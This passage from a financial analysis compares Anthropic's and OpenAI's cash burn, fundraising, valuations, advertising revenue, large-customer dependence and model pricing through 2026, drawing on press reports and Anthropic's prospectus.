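| Summer 2025, optimistic case | 4.7 | 15.2 | 38.9 | 70 | 2027 at the earliest (cash flow) |
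| January 2026 | – | 18 | 55 | – | 2028 (cash flow) |

Anthropic burned $5.6 billion in 2024. In early 2025, it expected to burn about $3 billion that year and to stop burning cash in 2027. By the summer, it expected cash flow of $17 billion in 2028, or 24% of revenue, in its optimistic case. Its January 2026 forecasts reportedly included revenue of $148 billion in 2029.

In November 2025, The Information and the Journal reported conflicting dates, 2027 and 2028 respectively, based on the summer forecasts. The size of Anthropic's revisions is further evidence that the two reports used different scenarios. The Information wrote that Anthropic had raised its most optimistic forecasts by 13% to 28%, and the rise for 2027, from $34.5 billion to $38.9 billion, is 13%. In January, The Information described the new 2026 figure of $18 billion as a 20% increase, which is close to the 18% rise from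 the summer's optimistic forecast of $15.2 billion.

It therefore looks as if The Information followed the optimistic case throughout, while the Journal used the base case. No outlet has published both cases in full, so this isn't settled. If this reading is right, the January change from 2027 to 2028 was a real delay within one scenario, and the 2028 date for positive cash flow belongs to Anthropic's optimistic case. Nobody has reported the base-case date as of January, which may have been later.

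Anthropic had raised its 2027 revenue forecast by 41%, but the date still slipped because the company expected the costs of training and running its models to rise even faster. OpenAI's forecasts changed in the same direction, but by much more. Sizing compute to sales forecasts does not keep spending low if those forecasts keep rising.

So far Anthropic has underestimated its revenue. Its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion was more than twice the base case from the start of that year and well above the high case. In mid-December 2025 it projected annualized revenue of $32 billion for the end of 2026, with a conservative goal of $28 billion, according to The Information. Annualized revenue passed $30 billion in early April. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly as much as the January forecast for the whole year.

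Amodei expects a profit in these conditions, and Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But the record covers less than two years of very fast growth. Amodei's policy is meant to protect the company in a year when demand falls short, and that hadn't happened yet.

### Cash burn as a share of revenue

In forecasts from summer 2025, both companies expected to burn cash equal to about 70% of their revenue that year. *Anthropic set to become profitable before OpenAI amid AI race* gives a 2025 burn of almost $3 billion on $4.2 billion of revenue for Anthropic, and $9 billion on $13 billion for OpenAI. Their plans diverged from 2026. The last column shows OpenAI's cash burn divided by its revenue, using the reported result for 2025 and the February 2026 forecasts for later years.

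| Cash burn as a share of revenue | Anthropic, summer 2025 | OpenAI, summer 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | about 70% | about 70% | 61% |
| 2026 | about 33% | 57% | 83% |
| 2027 | 9% | 57% | 92% |

Anthropic could reduce its cash burn from 70% of revenue to 9% without cutting spending. It planned to pay out $1.70 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, $1.33 in 2026 and $1.09 in 2027. If its sales tripled each year, its payments could grow to between 2.3 and 2.5 times the previous year's. OpenAI's payments would have to grow nearly as fast as its sales in 2026 and exactly as fast in 2027. This fairly small difference in growth over two years accounts for most of the gap between the two companies' burn rates.

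Some of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic reflects what they sell. Anthropic stayed out of image and video generation, which uses a lot of compute. OpenAI expected narrower margins than Anthropic and was spending more on pay to attract staff, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Leads OpenAI in Race to Profitability*.

The Journal reported that OpenAI would burn about 14 times as much cash as Anthropic, which fits these figures. The Information had put OpenAI's burn at $115 billion through 2029, and a fourteenth of that is about $8 billion. Anthropic expected to burn about $3 billion of this in 2025, leaving roughly $5 billion for the next two years. That was its base case before the January revision, and its revised shares have not leaked.

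### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI argues that a company that buys compute cautiously loses customers now and research later. When the Journal published the summer forecasts, a spokesman answered that "demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today", as Smith reported. In April 2026 OpenAI applied the argument to Anthropic in a memo to investors, which Kim obtained. The memo described Anthropic as "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve" and estimated that it would have 7 to 8 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2027. It also said that too little compute would eventually limit both the products a company could develop and the customers it could serve.

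Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, made the same charge in a memo to staff, which Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) covered on 13 April. She wrote that Anthropic's "strategic misstep to not acquire enough compute is showing up in the product", a passage that The Indian Panorama's *AI market is ours* quotes from The Verge.

Both memos came from a competitor trying to win customers and investors, and their estimate of Anthropic's capacity may be too low. When Patel supposed that Anthropic would have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at a cost of $100 billion a year, Amodei told him that "these numbers are too small". But Anthropic's own actions partly support the criticism. That same month it signed for about 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, called this "our most significant compute commitment to date" and said the purpose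 was to keep up with growth, according to Quartz (2026), which suggests that Anthropic's earlier orders had been too small.

Lost sales are hard to see in Anthropic's results, since its annualized revenue more than tripled in the three months before the memos. The criticism about research is potentially more serious, because it follows from Amodei's own example. In that example, if demand is one and a half times the forecast, the company's profit more than doubles but its research compute falls by half, which could weaken its next model.

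Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 don't show spending shifting from research to customers in that way. According to Kahn, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Research therefore took about 80% of the total, far more than the half in Amodei's example, in a period when demand had beaten every forecast. Moving another $2.4 billion from research to customers would have doubled spending on serving them and still left about 60% for research.

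Amodei had told Patel that demand decides how a company divides its compute, and these figures suggest that Anthropic had a good deal of choice in that division. Reserving compute for research may have contributed as much as ordering too little to the outages that customers complained about in the spring. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, though, and a company can't always switch chips from training to serving at short notice.

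## The sceptics' case that both dates depend on outside money

Both companies' plans assume that investors will pay for the losses until sales catch up with spending. Some analysts and journalists doubt that the companies can count on this. Either company could run out of money before its break-even date, in 2028 or 2030, if investors lose interest in AI or demand a much lower price. Smith wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI's strategy needed "near-constant fundraising" and could backfire if markets cooled.

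OpenAI had already pushed its date back by a year, and Anthropic apparently had too. Investors who accept such a delay may have to fund another year of cash burn.

Investors have waited years for profits before. Fortune (2026) gives the example of Amazon, which went public in 1997, stayed unprofitable for years and then did very well. But Amazon was not burning billions of dollars a year when it listed, as OpenAI is now, so its history doesn't show that investors will fund losses of tens of billions a year.

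### OpenAI's funding gap

In February 2026 OpenAI forecast that it would burn $218 billion from 2026 to 2029. According to *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a June note for the research firm PitchBook, the company had about $40 billion of cash at the end of 2025 and announced a $122 billion funding round in March. The table starts with the total of about $162 billion and subtracts the forecast burn year by year.

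| Year ($ billion) | Forecast burn | Money left at year end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 25 | 137 |
| 2027 | 57 | 80 |
| 2028 | 85 | −5 |
| 2029 | 51 | −56 |

On these figures OpenAI runs out of money around the end of 2028 and has to find about $56 billion more by the end of 2029. The $39 billion surplus forecast for 2030 would not cover that. The sum is only a rough guide, because it leaves out several things:

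- OpenAI may have started with less cash. Cape Fear Advisors put the figure at about $25 billion, perhaps because it did not count short-term investments. That would raise the gap to $71 billion.
- Investors in a round as large as $122 billion may pay in instalments or attach conditions, and the sum treats all of it as cash in hand.
- No company can safely let its cash fall to zero. OpenAI's forecasts imply payments of roughly $235 billion in 2029, so a reserve of just three months would be nearly $60 billion, enough to double the gap.
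- The forecast burn may exclude some spending on equipment and investments. In Rolfes's *OpenAI* (2026), a July note, PitchBook's estimate for 2028 rises from $85 billion to about $110 billion once it includes them.
- OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which helps. It pays Microsoft 20% of its sales, and the new terms cap the total at $38 billion through 2030. Rolfes puts the saving at $70 billion to $97 billion.

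If revenue follows the February forecasts, about $40 billion of the Microsoft saving would arrive by the end of 2029. That would close most of the gap, provided the forecasts assumed the old terms. But OpenAI's outlook worsened after the deal. In July it projected $278 billion of negative free cash flow through 2030. Subtracting the same $162 billion leaves a gap of $116 billion, about twice the February figure. If OpenAI still expects a surplus in 2030, the gap at the end of 2029 would be even larger.

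### How outside estimates compare

In the best-known outside estimate, published in November 2025, analysts at the bank HSBC concluded that OpenAI would need $207 billion of new financing by 2030 (PYMNTS, *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*). According to *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025), they assumed that 44% of the world's adults would use OpenAI's products by 2030, up from 10% in 2025, and that annual revenue would reach about $213 billion. They also assumed that cloud computing and AI infrastructure would cost $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030.

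HSBC made its estimate before the March funding round. Subtracting the $122 billion raised in that round leaves $85 billion, unless the bank had already counted some of that money. The next table shows this alongside the other estimates. The last column subtracts $162 billion from each of the others but only the March round from HSBC's, because the bank was already estimating new financing.

| Estimate | Period | Cash needed ($ billion) | Still to find ($ billion) |
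| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HSBC, November 2025 | to 2030 | 207 | 85 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 2026–2029 | 218 | 56 |
| PitchBook, July 2026 | 2026–2028 | 175 | 13 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 2026–2030 | 278 | 116 |

PitchBook's gap is the smallest mainly because its burn figures stop in 2028. Through that year, the gap in the February forecasts is only $5 billion. PitchBook's estimate is also not fully independent of OpenAI, since Rolfes took the 2026 and 2027 figures from the company's projections and extended them.

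HSBC built its own model, so its forecast is a better check. Its estimate of OpenAI's infrastructure costs looked high beside OpenAI's February plans, but by July OpenAI's own figure was even higher. The two now disagree mostly about revenue. OpenAI's July forecast for 2030 was well over 50% higher than HSBC's.

HSBC's forecast also depends heavily on how many users pay. Lichtenberg reports that raising the share of users who pay from 10% to 20% could add $194 billion of revenue, nearly as much as the gap, though OpenAI would have to spend some of that on serving those subscribers. The analysts said they did not know "the flexibility that OpenAI may have to adjust its commitment" if demand or funding fell short. If OpenAI can cancel or postpone much of its planned computing, as Friar's remarks about committing money in stages suggest, it could avoid part of the gap by growing more slowly.

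PitchBook's June note on OpenAI is less reliable. It repeats the mistake of calling $665 billion of planned spending cash burn. PitchBook also calculates that OpenAI would stop burning cash at $100 billion of revenue and a 42% gross margin. OpenAI expects to pass that revenue in 2027 and has forecast margins above 50%, yet it expects to burn $40 billion that year. PitchBook probably allowed too little for training costs.

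The note's valuation exercise is more useful because it shows what investors have to believe before they put in more money. Rolfes worked backwards from OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, assuming investors want a 10% annual return and cash flow grows 3% a year after the forecast period. OpenAI would then need free cash flow of $95 billion to $105 billion in 2030, but in February it forecast $39 billion. The 3% assumption is harsh, since OpenAI expected sales to grow by about half in 2030 and was unlikely to slow that much immediately. Still, investors at that valuation were paying for growth well beyond the company's own plan.

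Anthropic does not escape this problem. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, another June note, calculates that its $965 billion valuation required $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030, on revenue of at least $345 billion. (Rolfes assumed a 12% return for Anthropic. At 12%, OpenAI's requirement would be about 40% higher.) Three scenarios show how far opinion could move:

| Anthropic scenario | Gross margin | 2030 revenue ($ billion) | Estimated value ($ billion) |
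| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bear | below 35% | 150–200 | 180–290 |
| Base | 40–50% | 250–350 | 550–875 |
| Bull | above 55% | 400–500 | 1,150–1,650 |

In the bear case, Anthropic's value would fall by at least 70% even though its 2030 revenue would be more than 30 times its 2025 revenue. A company that can lose that much value despite such growth cannot count on raising money whenever it wants.

### When a supplier is also an investor

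Some of the companies' outside money comes from businesses that sell them computing. Microsoft and Amazon have both invested in OpenAI, and both rent it data centres. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors, according to Rolfes, and both supply it with compute. Critics call such deals circular. A simplified example, with a chip maker that spends 40 cents to produce each dollar's worth of chips, shows why:

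1. The chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI company.
2. The AI company orders $10 billion of chips and pays with that money.
3. The chip maker delivers chips that cost it $4 billion to make.
4. It reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of gross profit, and it still owns the shares.

The chip maker has in effect swapped chips that cost it $4 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. The AI company has its chips before any of its own customers has paid anything. A cloud company can do the same with rented computing and get its money back over several years. It can also invest through credits for its own services, as Microsoft did with OpenAI, so some of the money never leaves the cloud company.

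When a supplier invests in an AI company that buys its products, demand can look stronger than it is. The investment raises the supplier's sales, and other investors may take those sales as proof that AI is paying off. They may then value both companies more highly, which makes the next investment easier. If the investment stops, the orders stop too, so the supplier loses sales just as its shares in the AI company lose value.

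Lenders are exposed as well. Fortune (2025) reported about $96 billion of debt tied to OpenAI's partners, many of which were building data centres whose costs their revenue did not yet cover. According to Rolfes, shares in SoftBank, a large OpenAI investor, fell as much as 13% in a day in June 2026 after reports that OpenAI might delay its listing.

Defenders reply that this is ordinary vendor finance. Makers of aircraft and industrial machinery have long helped customers pay for their products, because the customer will earn money with the equipment and the maker wants the sale. Buying shares in an AI company also puts less strain on it than lending would, since it has nothing to repay if sales disappoint. The supplier takes that risk, so it has good reason to judge the company's prospects carefully.

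Vendor finance is sound if the final customers eventually pay enough to cover the equipment. OpenAI's customers do not yet pay that much. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, according to Rolfes, which was more than its entire revenue of $13.07 billion. On its latest forecasts for 2026, customers will cover about 44% of the roughly $80 billion it pays out. Investors' money will cover the rest, and much of that money will go to suppliers.

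Anthropic took in more cash than it paid out in the first nine months of 2026, so the criticism is weaker in its case. Rolfes estimated before the prospectus came out that 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue might come through Amazon and Google. Much of this presumably comes from businesses that buy Claude through those companies' cloud services, which is real demand even if a shareholder passes the money on. But Anthropic would lose a supplier, a sales channel and a source of capital at once if it fell out with either company.

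### What the two companies raised in 2026

| Month (2026) | Company | Raised ($ billion) | Valuation ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Anthropic | 30 | – |
| March | OpenAI | 122 | 852 |
| May | Anthropic | 65 | 965 |
| June | Anthropic | 35 (bonds tied to chips) | – |
| November | Anthropic | 118 (public sale and private placement) | about 1,500 |
| December | OpenAI | 11 so far, of 20 sought | 1,250 |

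Four investment firms, none of which supplies compute, led Anthropic's May round, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Reported totals for its November share sale differ depending on what they include. The base offering was about $81 billion. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees, plus $26 billion from a private placement, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026), a summary of the company's notice.

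Anthropic priced its IPO above the range it had offered investors, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. But people had first expected a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, a summary of a Financial Times report.

It is unclear how the shares have done since the sale. Dina, citing the Financial Times, put Anthropic's value at $1.4 trillion on 2 December, slightly below the sale price. Two days later Forlini wrote that the shares were 45% above the sale price. Both figures can be right only if the shares rose by more than half in between, or if the two valuations use different share counts.

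OpenAI had much more trouble raising money that autumn. Faisal reports that in September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When demand fell short, it cut the target to up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser said that no wealthy clients had expressed interest.

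Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors complained about the cash burn and how little OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI had told them in September that its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. Dina reports that an investor in both companies thought the gap between their valuations should be more than 20%. The valuations were $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion, a gap of 17%.

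Still, OpenAI was asking for a price 47% above what investors had paid in March. The slow round shows that they were reluctant to pay that much, but not that they would refuse to fund the company at all. OpenAI had faced a similar choice in June, when advisers reportedly told it to list for less than $1 trillion or wait until 2027. According to Rolfes, Altman rejected the lower price.

### How long each company can wait

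A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. The figure is plausible. OpenAI had $40 billion in cash at the end of 2025, has since raised $122 billion and $11 billion, and expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, which would leave $128 billion. The figure is also consistent with *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, which puts OpenAI's cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September.

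OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, which would leave it with about $90 billion. If it burned the $85 billion it forecast for 2028, the money would run out around the end of that year, which matches the February calculation. The $9 billion missing from the December round would cover less than six weeks of spending at the 2028 rate. OpenAI therefore does not need the round to survive 2027, and Rolfes found nothing that forced it to go public by a particular date. But it cannot reach 2030 on its present plan without raising more money.

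How much new funding dilutes OpenAI's shareholders depends on the valuation. Under the July projections, the company still has to raise about $105 billion after the latest $11 billion. New investors would get about 8% of the company for that sum at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or about 14% at half that valuation. Shareholders could bear either, but weak sales would both increase the amount OpenAI needs and lower its valuation, and perhaps put investors off altogether.

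According to Dina, borrowing is a poor substitute because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies and so pays high interest. OpenAI could also cut spending, but it would risk falling behind its competitors.

Anthropic can wait longer. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, it had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, including short-term investments and an unused credit line. Adding the November proceeds gives about $264 billion, twice what OpenAI reportedly holds, before fees and whatever Anthropic earned or spent in the meantime. If Anthropic burned $85 billion a year, OpenAI's highest forecast for any year, the money would last about three years.

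By the prospectus's figures, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion in cash since it was founded. Rolfes wrote in June that the company had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital, but that was the amount it had raised.

Anthropic could therefore miss its 2028 date by a year or two without needing investors to cover ordinary losses. Its contracts are a bigger risk, because it has committed to spend about $895 billion in future years, more than three times its liquidity, and most of that money has to come from customers. It also plans to borrow, so if sales grow too slowly to pay for the computing it has ordered, it will depend on outside money again.

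## Whether consumers or businesses are the surer source of revenue

Both companies need revenue from customers to cover most of their planned spending, and in early 2026 they were relying on different customers. OpenAI expected more than half of its 2030 revenue to come from consumers. Anthropic already earned most of its money from companies that use Claude for work, especially programming. By November, OpenAI too was selling more to businesses than to consumers.

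### OpenAI's 2030 forecast by product

The Decoder gives the parts of the forecast that OpenAI showed investors in February 2026.

| OpenAI's forecast for 2030 | $ billion | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumers | 150 | 53% |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and other business products | 70 | 25% |
| API | 47.5 | 17% |
| Hardware and other new products | 15 | 5% |
| **Total** | **282.5** | **100%** |

The total fits CNBC's report of more than $280 billion, but the breakdown is less consistent with its report that consumers and businesses would contribute nearly equal amounts. Business products and the API together come to $117.5 billion, so consumers would bring in 28% more than businesses. The gap narrows to 13% if hardware and new products count as business sales, but one of those products is a smart speaker, which is a consumer device. CNBC's source may have used different categories or rounded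 loosely.

Under the February plan, OpenAI's revenue from business products, which was $2 billion in 2025, would have to more than double every year for five years. The rest of its revenue would have to grow about 19 times over the same period. The plan therefore already relied on businesses for much of its growth, even though consumers remained the largest group.

### What each ChatGPT user would have to bring in

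Dividing the forecast revenue by OpenAI's target for weekly ChatGPT users shows how much more it would need from each of them.

| | 2025 | 2030 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users | 910 million (early 2026) | 2.75 billion |
| All revenue per weekly user | $14 | $103 |
| Consumer revenue per weekly user | at most $12 | $55 |

The $12 excludes business products but includes the API, because OpenAI's consumer revenue for 2025 has not leaked separately. OpenAI would need three times as many users and at least four and a half times as much revenue from each.

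The user target looks within reach. It requires growth of about 25% a year, and Sacra puts ChatGPT at more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, about 10% more than six months earlier. That is only slightly too slow, but it is far slower than the 10% a month Altman reported to staff in February, which would have brought ChatGPT to about 1.6 billion users by August.

Raising revenue per user is harder. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (袁, 2026), a Chinese-language analysis of OpenAI's slowing growth, reports that ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users on 2 December 2026. That is roughly one weekly user in ten. If one in ten still paid in 2030, at $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in $66 billion. Free users would add $37 billion at $15 each a year, the figure OpenAI forecast in 2025. The total, $103 billion, would be $47 billion short of the target.

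OpenAI could close that gap by getting about 18% of users to pay $20 a month, or about 26% to pay if half of the subscribers chose the $8 Go plan. If the paying share stayed at 10%, OpenAI would have to earn $34 a year from each free user instead of $15.

### Flat fees and usage fees

ChatGPT subscribers pay a fixed monthly price. 袁 points out that when someone on the $20 plan uses ChatGPT more, OpenAI's inference costs rise but its revenue doesn't unless that person upgrades. OpenAI therefore has to find more subscribers, sell more expensive plans or show advertisements to people who pay little or nothing.

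Companies mostly pay for what they use, and developers buy access by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's stronger models, costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes, according to Sacra. A coding agent, which works through a programming task largely on its own, may read thousands of files, change some, run tests and try again. If it reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000, the job costs $10 before discounts. One such job every working day costs about $2,500 a year, about ten times the price of a $20-a-month subscription, and a programmer can run several at once.

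According to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent nearly $1,500, about 20 times as much, 袁 reports. In the first nine months of the year, usage fees brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue. The other $6.9 billion came from subscriptions, some of which businesses buy.

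Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its own agent, Codex, that April. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* credits business adoption and Claude Code for most of the rise in Anthropic's annualized revenue, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026.

Anthropic also seems to have room to earn more from businesses. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay it $100,000 a year (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter.

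But companies can cut usage as easily as they raise it. In June the consulting firm Bain published a survey of nearly 1,000 companies that found "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Altman called corporate concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". A consumer who pays $20 a month is less likely to have to justify the expense.

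### Advertising since February 2026

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the United States, and the tests began in February. Fortune (2026) reported that the ads would appear below ChatGPT's answers for free users and Go subscribers. Altman had earlier called advertising a "last resort", according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials promising to keep Claude ad-free.

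| Date in 2026 | Annualized advertising revenue ($ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| March | 0.1 |
| 31 August | 1 |
| November, before the holiday sales | 2 |
| 30 November (Cyber Monday) | 3 |

The March figure comes from EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach*. The August figure comes from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which also reports tens of thousands of advertisers. Friar gave the last two figures at an event in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

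The $3 billion figure is weak because, according to 袁, it is based on a single day, Cyber Monday, one of the biggest US online shopping days of the year. OpenAI would have taken in about $8 million that day, compared with $5.5 million a day at the earlier $2 billion pace. The $2 billion figure is a better guide to normal business.

OpenAI has not published its advertising revenue for 2026. A rough estimate from the annualized figures is $700 million to $800 million, about 2% of the $35 billion in total revenue it expects for the year. In August, OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion of advertising revenue by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE. It will fall far short of that target if the figure meant revenue earned during 2026, but if it meant an annualized rate, OpenAI passed it on Cyber Monday, though perhaps only for a day.

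In 2025 OpenAI forecast revenue of $2 per free user for 2026. With about 900 million free users, its advertising business reached that pace only in November and probably earned less than $1 per free user for the year. The growth is still impressive for a business less than a year old, but advertising revenue would have to grow to more than 18 times its November pace to bring in $15 from each of the 2.5 billion free users in the 2030 calculation.

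Advertisers will pay more only if the advertisements work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced the August milestone, advertising agencies wrote on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT. Agencies often complain about new formats before they learn to use them, so the complaints may pass. Investors are also unsure. According to 袁, Friar said in December that they asked more about making money from ChatGPT's consumers than about anything except trust.

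### How much Anthropic depends on large customers

Anthropic's prospectus divides customers by the revenue each brought in over the 12 months to 30 September 2026. The averages below are calculated from Sacra's totals.

| Customer's revenue over 12 months | Customers | Total ($ billion) | Average per customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 or more | over 11,900 | 26.1 | about $2.2 million |
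| Less than $100,000 | about 40 million | about 9.2 | about $230 |

The average small customer therefore pays about as much as a ChatGPT user on the $20 plan. Anthropic earns nearly three times as much from fewer than 12,000 large customers as from all its small ones. More than 1,900 of the large customers brought in over $1 million each, and about 250 brought in over $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

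Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each, although none exceeded 10%. OpenAI's consumer business doesn't depend on any single subscriber. But Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers is falling. The top five brought in 21% of third-quarter revenue. If the same five companies led in both periods, their share in the first half must have been nearly 30%.

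Some large customers also compete with Anthropic, and as it sells more finished products, more of its customers have a reason to leave. Sacra cites Spellbook, a maker of contract-review software, which moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. The coding company Cursor built one of its own models on an open model from Moonshot, a Chinese lab.

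Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That is well above Rolfes's June estimate, which covered only Amazon and Google. Anthropic counts these customers' full payments as its own revenue. The marketplaces reach thousands of separate buyers, so relying on them is a different risk from relying on five very large customers, but all three cloud companies also sell rival models.

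Anthropic may also have to give up some revenue. Customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of sales in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Fried writes that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of queries to train another one. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could reduce its growth but did not estimate by how much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

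### What 900% retention means

*Net revenue retention* compares what a group of existing customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. Customers who have left count as spending nothing, and new customers are left out. Suppose ten companies paid $1 million each last year. Two have left, and the other eight now pay $90 million in total. Retention is $90 million divided by $10 million, or 900%.

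Anthropic's existing customers raised their spending much faster than outside analysts had assumed. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of 30 September 2026. In June, before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140% to 170% and considered 140% conservative.

They also supplied most of Anthropic's growth. Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year before. If the retention figure compares the same two quarters, customers from 2025 brought in nine times the year-earlier total, or about three-quarters of the later quarter's revenue.

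Retention can be high even when many customers leave. In the example, a fifth of them left and the figure was still 900%, because the others spent so much more. The high retention also reflects a year in which coding agents went from a novelty to a large item in company budgets, which can happen only once. Revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Four quarters at that pace would multiply revenue by 4.7, so even if existing customers supplied all the growth, retention would fall to about 470%.

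Contracts give a better idea of what customers will have to pay, but they cover very little revenue. Fried reports that many of Anthropic's customers make no multiyear commitment. On 30 September, according to Sacra, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than 11 weeks of sales at the third-quarter pace. Its own commitments to suppliers run for years. OpenAI's monthly subscribers can also leave at short notice, but a very large number would have to leave to do the same damage.

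### Price cuts and switching

Anthropic's usage revenue is exposed to falling prices. Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, or 47%. If customers had used Claude just as much at the old prices, it would have risen by $6 billion, or 52%. They might well have used it less, so the reductions probably lowered revenue by less than $600 million.

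The $600 million is weak evidence about later price cuts. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, and Anthropic responded 19 days later with Opus 5.5, which did most tasks as well as its Fable 5.1 at 40% of the price. Customers had at most a few days of the third quarter to switch to Opus 5.5. In October, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model, according to 袁.

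Some observers thought prices were already falling faster than usage could grow. In October, 赵 (2026) cited an index that put the price of Anthropic's tokens at a record low, in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*. Data from Ramp, a corporate card company, showed businesses using more AI while their spending stayed flat at best. But Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion that same month, so usage of Claude was evidently growing fast enough to outweigh the lower prices. A single month isn't enough to show whether usage will keep outpacing price cuts, especially just after a popular release.

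Subscriptions are partly protected from falling token prices, because a developer's bill falls with the price of a token while a ChatGPT subscriber still pays $20 a month. OpenAI would lose that advantage if a rival offered a similar chatbot for much less, and Google already offers its Gemini app to more than a billion people a month.

Developers switch models within weeks. OpenRouter, a service that gives them access to many companies' models, offers a rough measure in its users' estimated spending, which 袁 reports:

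- Opus 5.5 took 33.4% in its fourth week.
- GPT-6 Astra reached 23.9% about two weeks after its release in September.
- GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor, had only 5.9% at the same point, in early December.

Developers who choose OpenRouter are probably the ones most willing to switch, so these figures overstate how quickly large companies move. But Sacra writes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work to whichever model does a task best. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a run of Opus models that people disliked and to the strength of Astra.

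Consumers' loyalty is harder to judge because neither company publishes how many subscribers cancel. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users two weeks after the poorly received GPT-6.2 came out, which suggests that consumers care less about each release than businesses do. But spending by both groups grew less than OpenAI expected in October and November, and its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion.

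### A consumer company and a business company

In August 2026 it was still fair to call OpenAI a consumer company that had lost ground among businesses. In *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, Wheatley (2026) wrote that ChatGPT's growth had stalled while large companies were taking up Claude Code. OpenAI was turning towards agents that automate office work. It had just parted with Dresser, the revenue chief who had criticised Anthropic's compute planning in April.

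On 4 November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a Wall Street Journal conference that most of the company's revenue now came from sales to businesses. 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026) relays Reuters' account. 吕's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026) adds that businesses overtook consumers in the third quarter, after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work. Both articles rely on Brockman's remarks, and neither defines sales to businesses, though the term presumably includes the API.

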